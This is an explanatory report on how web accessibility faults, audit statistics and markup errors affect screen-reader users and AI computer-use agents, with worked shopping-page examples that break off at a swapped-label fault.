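# How web accessibility failures affect the reliability of computer-use agents

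## How do screen readers and computer-use agents read a web page?

Web accessibility is the practice of building websites so that people with disabilities can use them. Much of it depends on markup, the HTML code that identifies each part of a page as, for example, a heading, a link, a button or a box for a postcode. Blind visitors usually browse with a screen reader, a program that uses the markup to turn a page into speech or braille. Sighted visitors hardly notice when the markup is wrong because they go by how the page looks.

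A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a browser or desktop with clicks, typing or equivalent commands. Many agents receive a page through the structure that browsers build for screen readers, so a fault that stops a blind shopper at the checkout may also make an agent click the wrong button. Whether it does depends on what the agent receives, which varies more between products than popular accounts suggest.

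### From HTML to the accessibility tree

When a browser loads a page, it parses the HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of all the elements, attributes and text on the page. Scripts can change this tree at any time, and on many sites they build most of it. From the DOM the browser derives a simpler tree, the accessibility tree, and passes it to the operating system's accessibility interfaces. Screen readers and other assistive technology (the software and hardware that disabled people use to operate a computer) read it through those interfaces. Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, in *The Accessibility Tree*, compare it to an interface designed only for screen-reader users, one that describes the page's structure and omits whatever is purely visual.

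A button shows the whole path. The example in the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* is a button for posting a comment, which takes one line of HTML:

```
<button>Post Comment</button>
```

The browser turns it into this entry in the accessibility tree:

```
role:   button
name:   Post Comment
state:  focusable
```

A control's role is the kind of control it is, such as a button or a checkbox. *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2024), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards, sets out how browsers must expose each HTML element, so a `button` element has the button role in every browser. The accessible name, or name, is what the control is called. The state is its current condition. For example, a button can be able to take keyboard focus, a checkbox can also be checked or unchecked, and a menu can be expanded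 or collapsed. *Accessibility tree*, a page in MDN's widely used reference for web developers, adds a fourth property, the description, for explanations too long to serve as a name.

These few properties are most of what a screen-reader user hears about a control. In *Accessibility tree*, Myers gives the example of a ticked box on a mailing-list form, which Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, announces by its state, name and role as "checked, Unsubscribe, checkbox".

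### Where a control's name comes from

Role and state are fairly simple for the browser to settle. The name is harder, because several pieces of text may compete for it. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, counts half a dozen possible sources for the name of a single text box. W3C therefore prescribes an order. In simplified form, the current draft, W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), has the browser try these sources and stop at the first that yields any text:

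1. the text of other elements on the page to which the control points with the attribute `aria-labelledby`;
2. the text the author has written into the attribute `aria-label`;
3. the label that HTML itself provides, such as a `label` element for a form field or the `alt` text of an image;
4. the text inside the element, if its role allows that;
5. the tooltip, which in HTML is the `title` attribute.

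The comment button gets its name at step 4, from the words between its tags. A text box needs a label, because the text inside it is whatever the user has typed and so can't serve as its name.

Under this order, text written for assistive technology takes precedence over text that everyone can see. If a developer adds `aria-label="Submit"` to the comment button, the screen still shows "Post Comment", but the button's name becomes "Submit" for both a blind user and any agent that works from the tree. The rules on hidden text can also make the tree differ from what the screen shows. Under W3C's definition, text is hidden if the page's styling removes it from display or if it carries `aria-hidden="true"`. Fully transparent text and text positioned off the edge of the screen do not count as hidden, so they stay in the tree and can even name a visible control.

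### What ARIA adds

Attributes that begin with `aria-` belong to ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a W3C vocabulary that developers use to add or override roles, names and states. It exists because web applications contain controls that have no HTML element of their own, such as a set of tabs. ARIA changes a control's entry in the accessibility tree, and therefore what a screen reader announces, but not how the control behaves.

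The comment button is a real `button` element, so keyboard users can reach it, and once the developer has attached an action, a click, a tap, the space bar or the Enter key will trigger it. If the developer had instead styled a `div`, a generic box with no meaning, to look like a button and added `role="button"`, the accessibility tree would still list a button, but the Tab key would skip it and Enter would do nothing. For developers who cannot use a real button, Kulikowski and More's *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide on Google's site for web developers, recommends adding a `tabindex` as well as the role so that the Tab key can reach the box. The developer still has to write the code that responds to each key. Semantic markup, meaning HTML whose elements indicate their purpose, avoids most of this work.

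Developers also have to keep an element's states accurate. *Accessibility tree*, a glossary entry by Rocket Validator, a company that sells accessibility checks, gives the example of a button that opens a panel of frequently asked questions. The button carries `aria-expanded="false"` while the panel is closed. Opening the panel does not change that attribute, so the page's script has to set it to "true". If the developer forgets this, the tree still lists the panel as collapsed when it is open on the screen.

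W3C also publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard auditors use to judge pages. WCAG consists of testable criteria at three levels (A, AA and AAA). For example, criterion 4.1.2, a level A criterion, requires that software can determine the name and role of every control.

### How a screen-reader user moves through a page

Screen readers read a page aloud one item at a time, and few people want to hear all of it. They therefore offer commands that jump through the accessibility tree by type of element. In JAWS and NVDA, the two most common screen readers on desktop computers, pressing H moves to the next heading, and a number from 1 to 6 moves to the next heading of that level. Other commands move between links, form fields or landmarks, which are marked regions such as the navigation, main content and footer.

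To find something on a long page, most screen-reader users surveyed by WebAIM in July and August 2026 go through the headings first. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) reports that 67.8% of those who answered start this way, while 12.5% use the Find command, 9.7% read through the page, 6.7% go through the links and 3.4% use landmarks. Starting with headings is more common among advanced users (72.1%) than beginners (41.4%). The 1,780 valid responses came from people who chose to take part, so the exact shares may not hold for all screen-reader users, though headings also ranked first in earlier rounds. Some users combine methods. A respondent quoted in Heydon Works' *Responses To The Screen Reader Strategy Survey* starts on an unfamiliar page by searching for both headings and landmarks, to get "a general layout of the page".

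A screen reader user looking for a shop's opening hours might press H to move through the headings until the screen reader announces "Opening hours, heading level 2", then read on. Someone filling in a form moves from field to field and hears each one's name, role and state. Both methods work only if the page's author has marked up the headings and fields. The H key skips a line of large bold text that looks like a heading but isn't marked up as one.

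### The agent's loop

An agent repeatedly observes the page, chooses an action and carries it out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the feature that lets Claude models operate a desktop, calls this cycle the agent loop. The model isn't connected directly to the browser, so a program written by the developer sends it the user's request and an observation of the page. The model replies with an action, such as a click on a certain button. The program carries out the click, captures the updated page and sends that back. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a text answer instead of an action.

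Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, which covers a related tool for web pages only, includes a short example. The user asks Claude to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The program loads the page and returns five lines of text, among them these:

```
link "Getting started" [ref_2]
textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]
button "Search" [ref_4]
```

Claude can now reply with a click on `ref_2`. It has only the five lines and the web address, not a picture of the page. If the link's name had been "Click here", Claude would have had to guess or request more information.

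To save time, a model may also return several actions at once, such as clicking the search box, typing text, and pressing Enter. The program runs them in order and stops if one fails, but the model receives no new information between them. Anthropic notes that typed text goes into whatever the preceding click put in focus, so if a click lands on the wrong field without raising an error, the text is entered there.

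### Four ways to show a page to a model

An agent's observation channel is the form in which it receives a page. The four main channels are DOM text, the accessibility tree, a marked screenshot and a plain screenshot. The agent specifies a target differently in each channel.

With DOM text, the program sends the model the HTML as it stands in the browser, and the model picks out an element by its identifier or some other feature of the code. Nothing in the markup gets lost. The trouble is the volume. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, draws on a year of running a browser agent in production, and gives the example of a form with a text field labelled "Total Weight (kg)". That one field takes more than 100 lines of HTML, most of them nested boxes and styling hooks. In the accessibility tree it takes two entries, one for the heading above the field and one for the field itself.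 Without its description, the second reads:

```
ref=39 textbox "Total Weight (kg) Required question" focusable focused required
```

Besides producing a shorter text, the browser has worked out the field's name. In the HTML, the field has no label of its own. Its `aria-labelledby` attribute points to the heading, which contains the words "Total Weight (kg)" followed by an asterisk. The asterisk has an `aria-label` with the words "Required question". The browser follows the pointer, replaces the asterisk with its label and joins the two texts into one name. It leaves out the grey hint "Your answer", which the author had marked as hidden. A model that received the raw HTML would have to do all this itself, through a hundred lines, for every field on the form.

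Length also costs money, since AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Even the tree can be long. For pages whose trees had 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, Vardanyan used a small, cheap model to remove the irrelevant parts before the main model received the rest, which cut the total cost by about 57%. Anthropic tells developers to cap a reading of the tree at 50,000 characters, after which the model must ask for a narrower part, so an agent may see only part of a large page.

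The model uses the number in `ref=39` to identify the field. When the program reads the tree, it assigns each entry a reference and records which DOM element it belongs to. When the model asks to type into 39, the program looks up the element and types there, wherever it is on the screen. References can go stale when the page changes. Vardanyan describes a "Cancel" button with the reference 10 that is replaced by a "Delete" button with the same number when the page redraws. A model acting on the older reading would press "Delete" when it meant to press "Cancel". His system attaches a version number to each reference and refuses any that is out of date. Playwright's *Snapshots*, the guide to a popular tool that connects models to a browser, describes a similar safeguard in which a stale reference produces an error and a suggestion to read the page again.

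A marked screenshot is a picture of the page with numbered boxes drawn on it. The program searches the DOM for elements that look clickable, works out where each one sits and draws a box around it. The model replies with "click 5" and the program translates the number back into an element. Even this visual method depends on the markup, because a control that the program fails to recognise in the DOM gets no number. It also works better on sparse pages than on crowded ones. Vardanyan found that on a calendar with day cells 24 pixels wide, the labels overlap so much that the picture is unreadable.

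When a screenshot has no marks, the model points by giving coordinates. Google's *Computer Use* documentation for its Gemini models describes a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. If the model asks for a click at 450 across and 120 down, and the browser window measures 1,440 by 900 pixels, the program computes 450/1000 × 1440 = 648 and 120/1000 × 900 = 108 and clicks there. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats correct scaling of screenshots as the most useful single adjustment a developer can make, because when a click misses, everything after it fails.

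Clicking by screen coordinates requires no markup, so it works on applications such as Google Sheets and Figma, which draw their contents on a canvas, a drawing surface whose parts do not appear as separate elements in the DOM. But a coordinate identifies only a position on the screen. If an advertisement loads after the screenshot and pushes the page down, the click lands on whatever has moved into that position.

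### Which channels current products use

Advice to website owners often assumes that agents read only the accessibility tree. Search Engine Journal's *How AI Agents See Your Website (And How To Build For Them)* says the tree is fast becoming "the interface that determines whether" agents can use a site. Such advice commonly cites OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, which said that the company's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, used ARIA labels and roles to interpret pages, but not that it used nothing else. When Vardanyan tried Atlas on date pickers in October 2025, it behaved like an agent that works from screenshots, though OpenAI had not disclosed how it worked internally. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as its last day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

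The documentation that the main companies now give developers shows a mixture. OpenAI's current guide alone describes three arrangements.

| Tool | What the model receives | How the model points at a target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser use | Accessibility tree and screenshots | References or coordinates |
| Anthropic, computer use | Screenshots | Coordinates |
| OpenAI, BrowserToolset | Page text and a list of elements with role and label | References |
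| OpenAI, ComputerToolset | Screenshots | Coordinates |
| OpenAI, code execution | Output of scripts that the model writes, including screenshots | Coordinates, or a search for the element in the script |
| Google, Computer Use | Screenshots | Coordinates on a 0–1,000 grid |
| Playwright, MCP server | Accessibility tree, with screenshots as an option | References, with coordinates as an option |

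So not all agents rely solely on the accessibility tree, and Google's tool and both companies' desktop tools make little or no use of it. The tree still matters, however. Playwright's tool uses it by default, and Anthropic advises developers to prefer references wherever a page has a usable tree, because references still work when the layout shifts and reading the tree often uses fewer resources than a screenshot. Anthropic recommends coordinates for what the tree leaves out, such as canvas applications, embedded video and some embedded frames.

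The element list in OpenAI's BrowserToolset describes elements by role and label, as the accessibility tree does, but the developer's program decides what goes into it. In OpenAI's own sample, a form for visitor badges, the developer typed the list by hand. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends code execution, in which the model writes a short script to operate the page. The script may click at coordinates, or it may use Playwright to find the button named "Submit", which works only if the page has a button with that name.

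Kulikowski and More say that modern agents normally combine a list of controls from the DOM and the accessibility tree with a screenshot, which they use to check layout and grouping. When a tool offers both, the quality of the page's markup helps determine which one the agent uses. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* recommends that developers use element references for ordinary buttons, links and form fields, and switch to screenshots and coordinates for cases such as drawing applications, maps and custom controls built without accessibility.

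## How common are accessibility errors on the web, and what can audits detect?

The WebAIM Million, a yearly audit of the home pages of the million most popular websites, is the best-known measure of how well developers mark up their pages. Software does all the checking, so the audit counts accessibility errors, meaning faults that a program can detect. The average home page had 56.1 of them in February 2026, up from 51 a year earlier, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026). *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026), a summary by the British web agency Priority Pixels, adds that 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure, up from 94.8%.

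### How WebAIM counts errors

*The WebAIM Million* (WebAIM, 2025) takes its sites from Tranco, a ranking that combines several lists of popular websites. It excludes sites that return an error message, pages with fewer than 10 elements and pages with more than 5,000 links to the same domain. WAVE, WebAIM's testing engine, examines the DOM of each remaining page after scripts and styling take effect. An audit of only the HTML sent by the server would miss everything that scripts add.

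WAVE searches the DOM for patterns such as an image with no `alt` attribute or an empty button. WebAIM classes a match as an error only if it notably affects users and very probably violates WCAG at level A or AA. It counts each instance separately, so a page with 30 pieces of pale grey text on white has 30 errors.

The number of errors varies widely between pages. In the 2025 edition, 23.4% of home pages had five errors or fewer and a third had ten or fewer, so a minority of pages with very many errors pulls the average up. Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors and government sites 37.2. Pages in English averaged 39.8 errors and pages in Korean 86.4.

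### The six commonest errors

Six types of error make up 96% of the total. The table gives the share of home pages with at least one error of each type. The 2019 column comes from WebAIM (2019), the first edition of the audit, and the 2026 column from Priority Pixels' summary.

| Error type | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 | Leaves something without a name in the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast text | 85.3% | 79.1% | 83.9% | No |
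| Missing alternative text for images | 68.0% | 55.5% | 53.1% | Yes |
| Missing form labels | 52.8% | 48.2% | 51.0% | Yes, unless a placeholder supplies one |
| Empty links | 58.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% | Yes |
| Empty buttons | 25.0% | 29.6% | 30.6% | Yes |
| Missing document language | 33.1% | 15.8% | 13.5% | No |

A typical empty button is one that shows only an icon. A sighted visitor recognises the magnifying glass and knows that the button starts a search. If the developer has drawn the icon through the page's styling and written no text, the HTML and the resulting entry in the accessibility tree look like this:

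```
<button class="icon-search"></button>

role:   button
name:   (none)
```

An empty link has the same defect, because the accessibility tree lists the link without a name. An image without alternative text does more harm when it is a link, because the link may then have no name either. In 2025, 44% of images without alternative text were links.

Some form fields that WebAIM counts as unlabelled still have a name in the accessibility tree. WebAIM accepts a `label` element, an ARIA label or a tooltip as a label, but not placeholder text, the grey hint inside an empty field. Browsers use the placeholder as the field's name when they find nothing better, though it is often a poor name, such as an example of what to type. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter in a yearly study that covers 17 million sites, found that about a quarter of form fields get their name from a placeholder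 alone and another quarter have no name.

Text has low contrast when its colour is too close to the colour behind it. At level AA, WCAG requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text. Text below these ratios is hard for people with low vision to read, but it still appears in full in the accessibility tree. A missing document language also does not change the names, roles and states in the tree. It mainly affects screen readers, which may read a French page with English pronunciation.

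Nearly all of the increase in errors between 2025 and 2026 was in low contrast text, which accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average home page in 2025 and about 34 of the 56.1 in 2026. The remaining errors, which are the most likely to affect the accessibility tree, rose from 21.4 per page to about 22. There were 23.6 per page in 2019, so they have stayed at a little over 20 for seven years.

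The number of errors per page can stay the same even as developers get better at avoiding them, as form fields show. In 2019, home pages had an average of 3.4 fields, and 59% of them lacked a label. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found an average of 6.9 fields, a third of them unlabelled. Developers were labelling a much larger share of fields, but the number of fields had doubled, so the average page still had about two without labels.

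### How much worse did 2026 get?

Several commentators describe 2026 as the year progress reversed, and WebAIM suspects that third-party code and AI-assisted coding played a part. The reversal is real but modest, taking the web back to where it was in 2024, when the average page had 56.8 errors and 95.9% of pages had detectable failures. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the yearly share of pages with detectable failures has stayed between 94.8% and 98.1% since 2019, and suggests that a statistician would attribute the latest change to normal variation. Sampling error alone can't explain the change, because with a million pages it is only a few hundredths of a percentage point. But the audit doesn't cover the same million sites each year, because popularity rankings change, and a different mix of sites could move the share even if no developer's work got worse.

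A single site's result can vary much more. The University of Utah's home page ranked 15,886th for accessibility in 2021, 346,010th in 2024 and 22,640th in 2026, according to the university's *U of U homepage ranks in WebAIM’s top 5% for accessibility* (2026). In 2026, WAVE detected no errors among the page's 945 elements.

### Larger pages and more ARIA

Home pages have grown in every recent edition of WebAIM's audit. The average page had 782 elements in 2019, 1,257 in 2025 and 1,437 in 2026. The increase from 2025 to 2026 was 14%. Accounts of the 2026 edition, including Priority Pixels', give the one-year growth as 22.5%, but by WebAIM's earlier figures that is the increase since 2024, when the average was 1,173.

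The share of page elements with an error fell from one in 13 in 2019 to one in 26 in 2026 because pages have grown faster than errors. WebAIM warns against relying on this measure. A developer who wraps every paragraph in three extra `div` elements lowers the share of faulty elements without fixing anything.

ARIA use has grown even faster, to an average of more than 133 attributes per page, over six times as many as in 2019. Although ARIA exists to help assistive technology, pages that use it averaged 59.1 errors in 2026, compared with 42 on pages without it. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), a post on a web developer's blog, concludes that "wrong ARIA is worse than no ARIA".

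ARIA markup often creates barriers in individual controls. In 2025 WebAIM found that 35% of ARIA menus did so because they lacked other markup or behaviour that such menus need. ARIA can also damage a list, according to HTTP Archive. If a developer gives the list `role="presentation"`, the browser drops its structure from the accessibility tree, and a screen-reader user no longer hears how many items there are.

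The averages, however, don't show that ARIA caused the extra errors. Developers use ARIA most on complicated pages, such as those with pop-up dialogs, tabs and expandable menus, where there are more places to make mistakes. WebAIM has given this explanation since the first edition. Similarly, in 2025, pages with a valid HTML5 doctype, the opening line that tells the browser which kind of HTML to expect, had more errors on average than other pages (51.2 compared with 48.6). The doctype doesn't cause errors, but the pages that had it were larger, averaging 1,302 elements compared with 705.

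ARIA is also unlikely to be the main cause of the 2026 rise, because average errors rose more over the year on pages without it (from 27 to 42) than on pages with it (from 57 to 59.1). Isolating ARIA's effect would require comparing pages of the same size and type with and without it, which these averages do not do.

### Beyond the home page

People rarely complete a task on a home page, because they search, fill in forms and pay on other pages. WebAIM chose home pages because they are often the most visited and because research had found that their errors correlate with errors elsewhere on the site. But in a 2013 pilot study by Velleman and Geest, which WebAIM cites, it took the home page plus 13 randomly chosen pages to find 93% of the types of error on a site.

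HTTP Archive's study covers secondary pages as well as home pages and uses a different engine, axe-core, run through Google's testing tool Lighthouse. Its results are broadly similar to WebAIM's. In 2025, about 14% of sites had no valid language declaration, compared with 15.8% in WebAIM's audit, and 69% of mobile sites failed the contrast test, compared with 79.1%. HTTP Archive also counts individual controls, which gives a better idea of what a visitor encounters than the share of pages with at least one fault. About 9% of buttons on desktop pages and 11% on mobile pages had no accessible name.

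A third audit, AudioEye's *2026 Digital Accessibility Index* (2026), covers 166,457 pages on 6,161 American and European sites, and all but a few thousand are interior pages. AudioEye sells accessibility software and legal support, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It found 62 issues per page on average, with 62.4 on interior pages and 56.7 on home pages. The company presents the 10% difference as a warning to site owners that AI search sends visitors to the worse pages. But interior pages are also 18% larger, with 1,251 elements against 1,059, so they have about 50 issues per thousand elements, compared with 54 on home pages. By this measure, developers build interior pages no more carelessly than home pages, and the higher count per page comes from the pages' size.

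Some accessibility errors matter a great deal to anyone who relies on names and roles. AudioEye found failures of WCAG criterion 4.1.2, which covers both, on 74.8% of the healthcare pages. Form fields lacked labels or instructions on 49.1% of the retail pages.

AudioEye's averages can't show a trend, because the company has changed how much it tests. The 2023 edition of its index reported 37 issues per page, and the *2025 Digital Accessibility Index* (2025) reported 297, nearly five times the 2026 figure. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, AudioEye went from about 1,500 tests per page to 97,500, and from 25 WCAG criteria to 31. The company's chief executive, David Moradi, attributed the increase to better testing and said that the internet did not have eight times as many problems as before.

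The 2026 scan consisted of 207 million tests, or about 1,240 per page, against 25 criteria. AudioEye does not explain why the average fell to 62, but the most likely reason is that testing returned to roughly its 2023 scale. The sample also shrank, from 15,000 sites to about 6,100. The earlier average of 297 is doubtful in any case, because AudioEye's description of its method gives a total of more than 297 million issues on about 420,000 pages, or about 700 per page. The comparison between home pages and interior pages is more reliable, since both numbers come from the same scan.

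### What automated audits miss

A program can check whether a control has a name, but it can seldom check whether the name is right. A button that reads "Post Comment" on the screen and "Submit" in the accessibility tree has a name, so it does not count as an empty button. If a developer copies code and forgets to change the label, a phone number field may be called "Email address", and a check for missing labels will not detect the error.

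Tools can catch the crudest errors in alternative text. In 2025 WebAIM found that 13.4% of images with alternative text had text that was repetitive or plainly suspect, such as "image", "blank" or a file name. But rules of that kind can't detect that a photograph of brown boots is described as "black sandals". Tools can also miss images whose alternative text is wrongly left empty. Developers write `alt=""` to tell screen readers to skip a decorative image, so WebAIM doesn't count it as missing. In the first edition, 12.2% of all images were unlinked images with empty alternative text, and WebAIM thought that many of them should have had a description.

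Audits can also miss errors that appear only when someone uses the page. WAVE examines a home page after it loads, before anyone has opened a menu, chosen a date or submitted a form with a mistake in it. If a button that opens a panel of frequently asked questions never updates its `aria-expanded` attribute, the attribute is still correct until someone clicks the button. WAVE also misses unnamed buttons in a dialog that a script adds later. HTTP Archive notes that Lighthouse is weak on complex interaction too. Lighthouse can't reliably detect a keyboard trap, where a user can move into part of a page with the keyboard but not out again, or tell whether the keyboard focus moves to new content when it appears.

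A page can therefore have no detected errors and still contain a barrier, which is anything that hinders or stops a person in a task. Some barriers don't resemble coding faults. In a comment on *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, a reader who adapts computers for disabled people complains that audits ignore cookie pop-ups. These look different on every site and may cover the whole page, and some of the people he helps need 10 to 15 seconds to move the pointer to a button and click it. Error counts may even be lower on pages with these pop-ups. Pages with OneTrust, a common tool for managing cookie consent, averaged only 34.6 errors in 2026. According to Priority Pixels, WebAIM suggests that organisations careful about one kind of compliance are careful about others too.

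Whether an error is a barrier depends on what the visitor is trying to do. An unlabelled newsletter box makes no difference to someone looking up opening hours, but a single unnamed button at the checkout can prevent a purchase. WebAIM's average gives both errors the same weight. AudioEye rates severity and classes about one in five issues as high-risk, or 13 on the average page.

### What share of faults does software find?

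Published estimates of the share of accessibility errors that automated tools can detect range from about a quarter to more than half, largely because they measure different things. In 2019 WebAIM estimated that software can detect around 25% of possible WCAG failures. HTTP Archive cites a comparison of popular tools by British government developers in which every tool found less than half of the errors. The highest of these figures with a published method, 57%, comes from Deque, which develops axe-core. Deque's *Automated testing study identifies 57 percent of digital accessibility issues* draws on more than 2,000 audits of over 13,000 pages, which found nearly 300,000 issues.

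Deque counted issues, whereas the usual estimate of 20 to 30% counts the WCAG criteria that software can test. Suppose a page has 20 pieces of low-contrast text, which software detects, and one fault under each of four other criteria, which it misses. The software has detected faults under one of the five criteria (20%), but it has found 20 of the 24 issues (83%). Counting issues makes automation look better because a few detectable faults, especially low contrast, recur many times on a page.

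Both ways of counting are valid. Developers can use the count of issues to estimate how much of the repair work a tool will identify, and the count of criteria to see how many kinds of problem it will overlook. Deque has a commercial interest in a high figure, but according to its *Accessibility Coverage Report*, the study used only first-time audits so that earlier repairs would not distort the mix of faults. AudioEye, which also sells automated testing, gives an even higher estimate. It says that only 33% of issues require an expert human tester, which leaves two thirds to software.

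All these estimates are shares of the WCAG failures that someone has listed or found. HTTP Archive points out that some accessibility problems match no WCAG criterion, so the share of actual barriers that software detects is probably lower than any of these estimates. Nobody has measured that share on a large sample of sites.

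## How does faulty markup lead an agent to a wrong action?

A markup fault harms an agent when it leads the agent to mistake one control for another, or to misjudge what a click has done. A small shopping task illustrates this. A user asks an agent to put two blue T-shirts in size M in the cart, with nothing printed on them. Suppose the agent receives only the accessibility tree. On a well-built product page, the relevant part might look like this:

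```
link "Cart, 0 items" [ref_1]
button "Size" collapsed [ref_2]
textbox "Quantity" [ref_3]
textbox "Text to print" [ref_4]
button "Add to cart" [ref_5]
button "Save for later" [ref_6]
```

The agent opens the size menu, picks M, types 2 into the quantity field and clicks "Add to cart". It then reads the page again and finds that the link at the top has become "Cart, 2 items". The examples below each break one part of this page's markup.

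### An icon button with no name

Suppose the shop shows its last two buttons as icons, a cart and a heart, and the developer wrote no text for either. The tree now ends like this:

```
button [ref_5]
button [ref_6]
```

The agent can tell that both are buttons but not which one adds the T-shirts to the cart. It might choose by position, since shops usually put the main action first. It might also request a screenshot, if its tool offers one, or the HTML, where a class such as `icon-cart` would identify the right button.

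If the agent guesses wrong and clicks the heart, a message such as "Saved for later" exposes the mistake at once. But if the heart only turns red, the accessibility tree stays the same, and the agent may conclude that the button is broken. Vardanyan reports that even well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons that control date pickers and dropdown menus. An agent can safely click one of those to find out what it does, but clicking an unnamed bin icon could delete something.

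### A generic box that acts as a button

In this version the words "Add to cart" are back, but the developer has built the button from a `div` with a click action and no role. The tree contains the words without a control:

```
text "Add to cart"
```

If the agent's tool gives references only to controls, the agent has nothing to click. It may mistake the words for a caption, search the rest of the page for the real button, and report that the shop won't let it order. This failure is visible immediately, before anything reaches the cart. It is riskier if the agent finds a substitute, such as a "Buy now" button that leads straight to payment.

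Agents have some ways around this fault. Kulikowski and More advise developers to make the mouse pointer turn into a hand over anything clickable, because agents that read the page's styling treat this as a strong sign of a control. But *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), which proposes security checks for browsing agents, points out that neither an element's tag nor the accessibility tree always shows what the element does. A custom element, for example, does whatever its script makes it do.

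An experiment with advertisements shows how much button markup can matter. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a working copy of the website of the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung and gave agents ten tasks, such as taking out a digital subscription. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash through Browser Use, an open-source framework that works mainly from the DOM. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 300 initial trials. In follow-up tests, the researchers changed the markup of the subscription banners at the sides of the page and ran each version ten times per model. The table shows how many times out of ten the agent clicked a side banner.

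| Version of the banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image inside a link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with a button drawn in the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real `button` element laid over the image | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Description in ARIA attributes only | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Descriptive text positioned off the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The agents clicked a banner only when it came with a real button or a text description. ARIA attributes alone worked every time with Gemini and never with Claude, so giving a control a proper name in the accessibility tree may not help every agent. Browser Use evidently didn't rely on that tree alone, because Gemini also clicked the banner in all ten runs when the banner's description had `aria-hidden="true"`, which removed it from the tree.

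The zeros are limited evidence because the page always offered another way to subscribe. Agents that passed over the banners used the "Subscribe" link in the header, which worked just as well. OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots and could see the drawn buttons, also used the header every time. The zeros therefore show which control the agents preferred. The agents might have clicked a plain banner if it had been the only way to subscribe. All four systems date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

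### A field whose label is not linked to it

The quantity field and the print field now have visible labels, but the developer never linked the labels to the fields. Some designs show a label above its field while placing it after the field in the HTML, which produces this tree:

```
textbox [ref_3]
text "Quantity"
textbox [ref_4]
text "Text to print"
```

Labels usually come before their fields. A model that applies this pattern here will match "Quantity" with the field below it, `ref_4`, and type 2 there. The shop accepts the entry because "2" is valid text to print on a T-shirt. The quantity stays at its default of 1, so the user is about to buy one T-shirt with a 2 on it.

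Nothing on the product page signals a mistake. The agent can still catch it in the cart if the cart shows the printed text and the agent checks it. Otherwise the user finds out when the parcel arrives. Kulikowski and More recommend the standard repair, a `for` attribute that links each label to its field.

### A menu that does not report whether it is open

Suppose the script that opens the size menu never updates `aria-expanded`. After the agent's click, the menu is open on the screen and the tree contains a contradiction:

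```
button "Size" collapsed [ref_2]
option "S" [ref_7]
option "M" [ref_8]
option "L" [ref_9]
```

An agent that notices the options can choose M, but one that relies on the incorrect `aria-expanded` state will infer that its click failed and click again, which closes the menu and removes the options. The tree now correctly describes a closed menu, so the agent clicks once more. If the developer had omitted `aria-expanded`, the agent would have had no false state to act on and would have had to look for the options.

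In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 2,910 short tasks with common page controls and found that 55.8% of the failed runs they analysed ended in a repeated action. They treat this repetition as a symptom because it occurred alongside every kind of underlying failure, including menus that closed before the agent made a choice.

The accessibility tree may also fail to show which size the shop has recorded. Many custom menus store the choice in a hidden form field. *What It Is, Not What It Says* notes that such a field is absent from the tree, although the browser submits it with the form. The agent may highlight M without confirming it, while the hidden field still holds S. Blind people face a similar problem. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), which presents a checker for navigation barriers, describes someone who presses Enter on a highlighted airport and believes it has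 been selected, though the field still contains only part of the name. In the shop, the error becomes visible in the cart at the earliest.

### A confirmation message that vanishes

When the agent clicks "Add to cart", the shop displays "Added to cart" for four seconds and then removes the message. On this version of the page, the link at the top reads "Cart", with no count. If the program reads the page after that message is gone, the tree is identical to the one from before the click. The agent naturally infers that the click did nothing and clicks again, so the cart now holds four T-shirts.

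In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked an agent that works from screenshots to click a notification that disappeared after 4 seconds. The agent took 5.3 seconds to respond. It succeeded in every trial when the page was paused while the model worked, and in none when the page kept running. That agent saw the notification but was too slow to click it, whereas the shopping agent never receives the message. Chen and Wang class missing a message entirely as a separate failure, which a faster click can't fix because the program has to keep watching the page while the model works.

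Whether an agent sees briefly displayed content can depend on luck. On the cloned news site, Nitu and colleagues put a coupon code on the third slide of a rotating display. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in every run, but only because it was slow enough to still be on the page when the slide appeared. The faster models left too early.

Short messages of this kind, called toasts, also did badly in tests reported in *Affora* (Gao, 2026), which proposes design rules for pages that both people and agents use. Across plain HTML and eight popular component libraries, the agent completed the toast task in 10 of 27 attempts, compared with 19 of 27 for dialogs. Three attempts per library are too few to rank the libraries. One of Gao's rules is that feedback should persist, as it does in the well-built version of the shop, where the cart link keeps count.

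### A label that contradicts the visible text

For the last fault, a developer has copied the code for the two buttons and mixed up their ARIA labels. On the screen the page looks normal. So does the tree, except that the two names have changed places:

```
button "Save for later" [ref_5]
button "Add to cart" [ref_6]
```

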